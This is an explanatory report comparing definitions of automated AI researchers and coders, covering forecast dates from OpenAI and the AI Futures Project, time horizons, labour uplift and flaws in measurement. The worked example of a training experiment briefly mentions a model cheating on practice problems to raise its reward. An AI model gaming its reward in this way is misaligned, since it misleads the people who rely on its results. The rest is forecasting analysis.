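# What counts as an automated AI researcher: the competing definitions and the disagreement over dates

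## What AI research involves and why the milestones differ

AI research and development is the work of improving AI models: choosing directions, designing experiments, writing code, running the experiments, analysing them and reporting the results. The companies that build the most capable models want AI to take over much of this work, and many people have published dates for when it will. These dates are hard to compare. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it already had an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave an earlier date for a milestone that sounds harder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company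 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spoken of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within one to two years.

The three dates put the superhuman researcher before the ordinary one, partly because the speakers hold different beliefs about how fast AI is improving. They are also describing different milestones, and one of the dates is a company's target rather than a forecast.

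Many of the best-known dates come from lab insiders, meaning current or former employees or leaders of a frontier AI company. They include Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away" (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo also counts, because he worked on OpenAI's policy team before leaving in mid-2024 and then founding the AI Futures Project (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). His co-author Eli Lifland has a strong forecasting record but has not worked at a frontier AI company, so the group's joint forecasts are only partly an insider's view.

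Insiders see unreleased models and internal data, but they may also have a financial interest in the answer. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Outsiders have less access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

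### Where the phrase "automated AI researcher" came from

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) used a similar phrase when it set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent. OpenAI planned to then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. Aschenbrenner contributed to the announcement.

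Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, widened the idea from alignment to AI research as a whole. It is unclear whether anyone used the exact phrase "automated AI researcher" before him. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and he used that ability as his definition of AGI. The second, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes the job as a loop of reading the literature and thinking of questions, implementing experiments to test the ideas, and interpreting the results.

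The second essay describes a weaker and a stronger version of an automated AI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of "junior software engineer interns" first, and distinguished them from "real" automated researchers, which would have read every machine learning paper and would run in millions of copies. He also guessed that a "proto-automated-researcher" might exist in 2026 or 2027, with full automation a year or two later, so someone quoting "Aschenbrenner's date" could mean either.

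In October 2025, OpenAI set its own date for an automated AI researcher before it had settled what the term meant. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, chief executive Sam Altman said on a livestream that the goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means", rather than argue over a definition of AGI. The Information's report on the same event credited the dates to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and explained the term as AI that can conduct research to improve itself, a definition broad enough to fit almost every milestone in use.

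### One experiment, from idea to merged result

Measuring how much of AI research a system can do requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its closest entry to a researcher at an AI company begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any computing job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a replacement list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' work by the same scheme, and lists the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

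Suppose a researcher notices that a model stops too early on long debugging jobs. She suspects that a different mix of practice problems would help during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Her first two steps require no code. She decides whether the idea deserves several weeks and a share of the company's chips when a dozen other ideas need the same chips. Then she designs a test, such as training a small model once with the old mix and once with the new one while keeping everything else identical, and decides in advance what result would count as a success.

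In the building phase, she codes the training changes, collects the new problems and puts together an evaluation to measure persistence. Next she runs the experiment. Epoch AI divides this phase into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping models that are already serving users stable. In her case, a machine may fail overnight, or the reward may climb suspiciously fast because the model has found a way to cheat on the problems.

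Suppose the score goes up by three points. Analysis means working out whether that is noise, whether the model has got worse at something else, and whether the gain would hold in a model a hundred times larger. The researcher then has to communicate the result to the team that runs the main model, which decides whether to scale the recipe up. Her change is merged into the core training run only if that team agrees. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

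Coding takes up much of a researcher's time. In an earlier study, Epoch AI interviewed researchers and found that forming hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, though both are crucial. Six of the eight participants predicted that an AI able to solve the kind of test tasks under discussion would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. But the share of hours automated is a poor guide to how much faster research would go. Aschenbrenner applies a standard lesson from economics, that when 70% of a job is automated, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. If a project takes ten weeks, seven of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 3.7 weeks, a speed-up of 2.7 times, and it would take three weeks even if coding were instant.

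According to OpenAI's usage data, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) mostly produced research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August, technical help and monitoring of runs had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. The data measure how much text agents produce, so they probably understate planning somewhat, since a decision that redirects a whole team may take one paragraph.

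Epoch AI's list also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Much of the argument over definitions concerns the step from 4 to 5. The authors call their ratings subjective. They also worry that the list may not fit future systems, which might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. For example, an AI that can pass its findings directly to other AIs may never need to write a summary memo.

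### Taste, time horizon, uplift and pace

Four measures come up again and again in the forecasts.

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a frontier lab who kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher who said he could already predict the results. Taste saves computing power, which no company has enough of. It matters most when people are deciding what to work on and designing experiments, and it is hard to test because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

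A time horizon is easier to measure. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, puts GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, at about 30 seconds on METR's version of the measure. A horizon should be reported with its success rate because the same model has a longer horizon at a lower rate. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026, the most advanced model's horizon was an hour and ten minutes at 80%, and it would have been longer at 50%.

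Forecasters have relied heavily on this trend, but some now doubt that it is a sound basis for their forecasts. Epoch AI points out that the tests behind it leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to automating a company's coding, or whether any finite one would.

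Those three authors prefer labour uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track how long the excess over 1 takes to double. Going from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, and going from 2 to 3 is the next. However, much of the data consists of workers' own estimates, which may be too high.

A pace multiplier describes the output of the whole enterprise, measured by how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than they did in some earlier period. METR estimates that Anthropic's multiplier is about 2 and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025. A different baseline would change the number. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland, Halstead and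 colleagues convert into a multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone.

That 1.7 is different from a labour uplift of 1.7, which would be a much smaller achievement. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, so doubling everyone's productivity without adding chips should less than double the pace. Aschenbrenner, for example, guessed that a millionfold increase in research effort might speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold.

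All of these numbers also depend on whether someone is describing what a system can do or how a company uses it. Chan and colleagues separate the two. They treat capability tests as early signs that automation is possible, and look to other evidence, such as how researchers spend their time, for automation in practice. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure describes use, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents but not how many researchers they could replace. Use can also understate capability, since a company may hold back a capable system because it is expensive or not yet trusted.

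### What a forecast date means

A single year is usually a summary of many possible years. Suppose a forecaster spreads her expectations for some milestone like this:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031 | 10% | 80% |
| 2032–2035 | 10% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

Her mode, the most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the year her cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2029. Her 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to 2035. Although she considers 2027 more likely than any other year, she thinks the milestone will probably not arrive then.

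This has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an AI company that automates its own research, and many readers took the title as a prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Forecasters also revise their medians. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

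In its November statement, the group goes further than giving a mode. It says the superhuman AI researcher will *likely* arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The same post gives a probability between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. OpenAI gives no probability for its March 2028 date.

### The five kinds of milestone

The milestones differ in how many of the six phases they cover and in what they describe. Some describe a system's abilities, some a choice that a company would make, and some only the speed of the result.

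- Coding milestones, such as the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's later automated coder, concern software engineering, which falls mostly in the build phase.
- OpenAI's two milestones take human jobs as their model, with the intern carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction and the automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, doing more.
- Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a very large population of AI systems, each at the level of top experts in many fields, of which AI research is only one.
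- Full automation is the point at which human workers add nothing of importance in any of the six phases.
- Speed thresholds depend on the pace of progress, and Anthropic's, in the summary given by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

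## The superhuman coder and the automated coder

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI research speeds up sharply once the leading company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set numerical thresholds for this in *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement behind the scenario's dates. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. On average, each copy must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI must also be able to do this in any human researcher's area of expertise.

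A company with 200 research engineers would therefore need 6,000 copies, each doing in one working day what the company's best engineer does in six weeks. Speed is measured by finished work, so an AI that types 30 times faster than a person but spends most of its time on dead ends would not qualify. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that the forecasters expect AI companies to be using for automated research by then.

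The definition covers implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities. Suppose the researcher who wanted to test a new mix of practice problems spent seven weeks of her project coding. A superhuman coder would finish that part in about a day. She would still have to decide whether to use the chips on the idea, and the training runs would take as long as before. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first superhuman coder will have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a frontier company, but they do not require it.

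### Extending the time-horizon trend

They forecast the milestone in two ways. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

The two forecasters then had to decide how long a horizon was enough. Jurkovic, who was at Harvard and interning part-time at METR, chose about a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real projects, but he raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because the people who set the human times were new to the code and competent rather than outstanding. His 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

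They settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling every seven months over 2019–2025, but every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a slowdown.

Under these choices, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years. A working year has 2,000 hours, so this is roughly an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16 doublings.

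| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | about 16 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

The full method adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than the ones they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research on the way to the milestone. Lifland ran thousands of simulations to cover the uncertainty in each number, and his median was August 2027.

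### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Typical tasks are speeding up code that runs on AI chips or fine-tuning a small language model. Scoring is automatic, and METR had recorded what human experts achieved in up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and counted the benchmark as solved at an average score of 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. The top AI score at the time was roughly 0.6.

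A system that solved RE-Bench would still be a long way from replacing a company's engineers. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps in order and estimated how many months each would take to close if AI progress continued at its 2024 rate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates using the same list.

| What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
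|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| The same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| The same from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| All of this with 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
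| Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, but these totals are only a guide because medians of skewed distributions do not add exactly. The simulation then shortened the calendar time, on the assumption that AI would speed up research more and more as the gaps closed. Lifland expected AI to be making algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster by the time the superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times.

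### Forecasts for a single definition

Each forecaster also gave an overall forecast that allowed for things outside the models. These were the medians in April 2025, with 80% ranges:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
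| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028, five years before FutureSearch's, even though the forecasters were using the same unusually exact definition. A little of that gap may come from different assumptions. The published forecast assumes no government slowdown, but *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast*, by Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, lists government intervention among the company's reasons for moving its overall median to 2033.

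Most of the gap comes from disagreement over how hard the work is. FutureSearch disagreed most about working without feedback. Companies train models on tasks where a person, another model or a set of tests can judge the answer. Schwarz argued that if a task takes six months, it is hard to see how a company could gather examples and check results much faster than that. Lifland agreed that AI had improved more on easily checked tasks than in real use. But he thought that an AI able to finish very long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, since long projects involve a lot of it.

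FutureSearch also objected that the forecast underrated the teamwork in engineering. Under the definition, humans set research priorities, including whether to optimise a piece of code. But a team told to speed up that code still has to choose an approach, divide the work and fit the results together. The AI has to do this engineering too, so "coding" here means more than writing code. Schwarz named communication between agents as the most likely unforeseen difficulty. Lifland's estimate for handling several interacting projects was only 1.4 months, because he expected an AI that could manage very large coding jobs to have most of the necessary skills already.

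### Problems with the model

The superexponential curve drew the heaviest criticism. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, and the sum never exceeds 45. So the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. This happens for any starting horizon and any target, so even an AI that could manage only a microsecond of work in 2025 would become a superhuman coder before 2029.

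Lifland replied that the inputs should not be varied separately. He thinks the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, so anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a lower chance of such growth. In May 2025 he made that chance rise with the horizon in the model and added uncertainty about how quickly the doubling time shrinks.

He defended the basic idea in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He argued that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, but an AI that could complete a 100-year task would need few extra skills for a 500-year one. It would already be able to plan, notice its mistakes and change course.

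That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the curve should rise sharply. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and put that point in 2045 with equal justification. Lifland called the problem unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that people broadly agree how to extend. He also admitted that the original 10% was a crude choice.

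"Benchmarks and gaps" relied less on its benchmark than the name suggests. A curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores predicted that AI would solve the benchmark in 2026, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' own date ranges, which for Lifland and FutureSearch ran from September 2025 to January 2031. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the work "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered necessary because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

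Some of the problems were plain mistakes, and the most important ones exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times faster today and will make it 8.5 times faster at the milestone. The forecasters meant the speedup at the halfway point to be about 1.9 times, but a bug in the code made it about 3.1. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this made the model's median date about nine months too early.

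The model also left out diminishing returns. In the model, an AI that doubled research output would double the speed of progress indefinitely, even though the easiest improvements run out first. Correcting this was the largest single change in Lifland's May 2025 revision. His median moved to February 2029 under the time-horizon method and March 2030 under benchmarks and gaps. Under both methods, 2027 was still at least tied for the most likely year.

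### From superhuman coder to automated coder

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model and changed its main coding milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The test compares a present-day company that has its human coders and no AI with a version of the same company that has no human coders and runs the AI on up to 5% of its computing power. The AI qualifies if the second version gets its coding done as fast as the first. The group later described the milestone as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

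On AXRP, Lifland described the superhuman coder in the same form, as an AI that a company would value as highly as having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up 30 times. An automated coder only has to match the workforce that the company actually has. The superhuman coder is the harder milestone, because the factors of 30 multiply the human workforce that the AI has to match. Filan at first thought the automated coder was harder, because he took those factors to be help given to the AI.

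The change therefore removes the requirement for enormous numbers and speed but still requires that AI can do the whole job. It also makes the milestone harder to see from outside. Human engineers could still be useful after an automated coder arrives, and Lifland expects that they will be. A company with both would get more done than a company with either alone, so it might keep hiring engineers after it has an automated coder. No company is likely to face the choice in the definition, and the test ignores the disruption of suddenly removing AI from everyone's work.

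Changing the milestone from the superhuman coder to the automated coder probably brings the forecast date forward by about a year. In the 2025 table, the extra copies and speed accounted for 6.9 of Lifland's 43 months. He later found a mistake in his reasoning and corrected the estimate to 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data used. The new model gives a similar gap. With Lifland's settings, its median for the automated coder was late 2030, and a run with every setting at its median reached the superhuman coder in December 2031.

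The project has said little about why it switched. On AXRP, Lifland mentioned only "various reasons". The new model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, and its first stage ends when AI can do all the coding. For marking that point, whether AI can replace the project's coders may matter more than whether it can outwork 900 times as many coders. The next stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which must also match the best human's research taste.

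The group's dates before and after the switch are easy to misread, because the milestone became easier while the dates became later. For the superhuman coder itself, the old time-horizon method with median settings and superexponential growth gave January 2027, nearly five years before the new model's date. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone. It attributes about one year each to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the inclusion of the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out, and various changes to the other estimates.

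### Why a time horizon may not be enough

The December 2025 model still relied on METR's trend, but it now related the time horizon to "effective compute" instead of the date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a company's supply of chips grows more slowly, for example, the forecast time horizon also grows more slowly.

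The model still needed a horizon at which AI could replace the coders. Kokotajlo wondered at the time whether a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. There may be no right number. On the natural reading, an AI with a one-year horizon is a better choice than a human for coding tasks much shorter than a year and a worse choice for much longer ones. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would then have no finite horizon. A steady exponential trend gives a finite horizon on every date, so it would never reach that level.

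METR's actual measurements record how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people do. An AI that outperformed every human on very long tasks but still failed at most of them would have a finite time horizon.

The date depends heavily on the choice of curve. With superexponential growth, Kokotajlo's settings gave an automated coder around 2029. With exponential growth and nothing else changed, they gave 2034, or 2030 if he used the faster doubling time of recent models. Progress is also becoming harder to measure. By the time of the AXRP interview, the best models could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, and longer tasks are expensive to build and to time people on.

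### Estimating the date from uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive. Their favourite extrapolates labour uplift, measured for coding alone. The simplest version assumes that the excess over 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

uplift − 1 = (uplift today − 1) × 2^(months from now ÷ doubling time in months)

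Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at which an automated coder arrives at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time has these effects:

| Change | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated coder arrives at an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
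| Uplift was 1.2 in August 2026 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | June 2029 |

The figure of 32 is the median from the group's full model. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only four months, whereas the two forecasters' required time horizons in 2025 were more than six doublings apart. The method's main attraction is that the date depends so little on the threshold.

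Its weakness is the data on uplift, which vary widely. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because the people who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 gave an average of 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for research and development labour as a whole, so the figure for coding alone would probably be higher.

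The doubling time is even less certain. It is based on two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

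A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post also raised a problem of principle. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, while the automated coder has to work without people. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the remaining 5%, uplift would be 20, but a company without human engineers still couldn't finish the work.

The full model partly deals with this. It represents coding as a range of tasks of varying difficulty, and the automated coder arrives only when AI can do the full range well enough for the company to prefer it to its human coders. The present level of uplift and its growth rate determine how much more capable AI must become. But today's growth comes mostly from tasks that AI can already help with, so it is weak evidence about how hard the last few tasks will be.

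The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Of the three methods, the AI Futures Project gives the most weight to uplift.

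All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share the same model of how fast AI will improve, though they differ in how they set the capability an automated coder needs. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

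As a further check, Kokotajlo compared real progress with the *AI 2027* story and judged it to be about 75% as fast. The story reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the story's speed, that would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take until early 2028.

The resulting medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Until August the group had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and some members had assumed there would be none.

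## OpenAI's automated research intern and automated AI researcher

OpenAI named its two milestones after jobs, and both cover more than coding. A research intern's tasks can come from any phase of the work, from designing an experiment to interpreting its results. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal, and defined "intern" in the same announcement.

### From the livestream to the September definition

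Altman and Pachocki presented both goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In a post the next day, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces, Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

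Neither statement specified how long or difficult a task the intern should manage. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an account of the livestream, Pachocki described an intern that would significantly speed up researchers' work by using a lot of computation. The natural way to test that would be to measure labour uplift.

By the spring, OpenAI planned to build an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days, according to Heaven's (2026) interview with Pachocki for MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Roadmap to Build a Fully Automated AI Researcher* calls this intern a proof of concept for limited research problems and describes the planned agents as working for hours or days with minimal human direction.

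On 6 September OpenAI defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said these include "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

| | What the intern does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up researchers' work by using a lot of computation | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Limited research problems, with tasks that take a person a few days | Give minimal direction to an "autonomous" system |
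| September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, including some that take a few days | Direct the system |

OpenAI had been using "a few days" for about six months by September, so it did not come up with that length then to fit its results. It did drop the word "autonomous", which may be a smaller change than it looks, since a person can direct an agent by giving it a task and then leaving it alone. But "under human direction" also covers an agent that gets stuck every hour and needs a person's help, which "autonomous" would rule out.

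None of the three versions specifies a success rate. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The complaint is fair, but the missing success rate matters more, because an outside examiner using the same definition would also have had to invent a pass mark.

Before the September announcement, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had already applied a different test. He told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. An AI could pass this replacement test while failing more often than a person would, because it costs less and can try again within minutes. It could also pass while being useless at the remaining tasks.

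### What the September figures measured

OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", but it did not say which measurement had to reach what level. Much of what it published concerns how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

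The figure that got the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek converts this to 24.8 hours of agent runtime, which a researcher could reach by keeping four agents busy for a little over six hours each. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreads the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. Because the figure measures runtime, an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds to the total, and a slower model doing the same work would raise it. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

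There was better evidence that agents were doing useful work. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown. They were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have taken over troubleshooting that used to interrupt human colleagues. But this troubleshooting consists mostly of short tasks, so it provides little evidence about work that lasts several days.

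OpenAI also reported that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would take. Kahn describes them as the time the agents took, which could be much shorter.

Planning makes up a minimal share of agents' output. This doesn't count against the intern goal, because OpenAI's definition of an intern leaves people to set the direction. It matters much more for the 2028 goal of an automated AI researcher.

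### How OpenAI counted successes

In November OpenAI published rates for tasks that agents completed with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work. From the start of August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counts the rest as failures and says that agents "fail 75%" of these coding tasks. Some of that 75% must be tasks that the agent finished after a person stepped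 in, so the true failure rate is probably lower.

Low unaided success on serving code still suggests that OpenAI did not have an automated coder in October, because an automated coder would have to write such code reliably without human fixes.

For its September figures, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work. The classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded and whether a person had intervened, and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two sets of rates may not match exactly.

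The time estimates are a weak point. METR bases its time horizons largely on people's attempts at the tasks, but OpenAI used a classifier to estimate human time and didn't time people redoing each delegated task. If the classifier tends to overestimate human time, it will put some one-hour tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and the success rate for that range will look too high.

In September OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks, the classifier labels 30 of the outcomes uncertain, and 35 of the other 70 tasks succeeded. The reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 65%, if they all succeeded. Tasks with a clear outcome also tend to be well defined, which suits the definition of an intern but makes the rates a poor guide to research in general.

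The gap between 79% and 25% might partly reflect how long the tasks take. If a typical monitoring task would take a person half an hour and a typical serving task would take two days, agents would do better at monitoring even without any special skill at it.

### When researchers choose the tasks

The success rate of agents at OpenAI doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents over that period, so the increase does not reliably measure how much the agents improved.

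The effect could be large. For example, agents that never improve might complete 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones without help. If 26% of the tasks that researchers delegate in March are tidy, the agents complete 23% overall. If the researchers then learn what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate in October are tidy, the overall rate doubles to 46%.

The overall rate can also stay the same when agents get much better at both kinds of task. Suppose the agents improve to 80% on tidy tasks and 30% on messy ones, and the researchers respond by trusting them with more of the messy work. If 32% of the tasks are tidy in October, the overall rate is again 46%.

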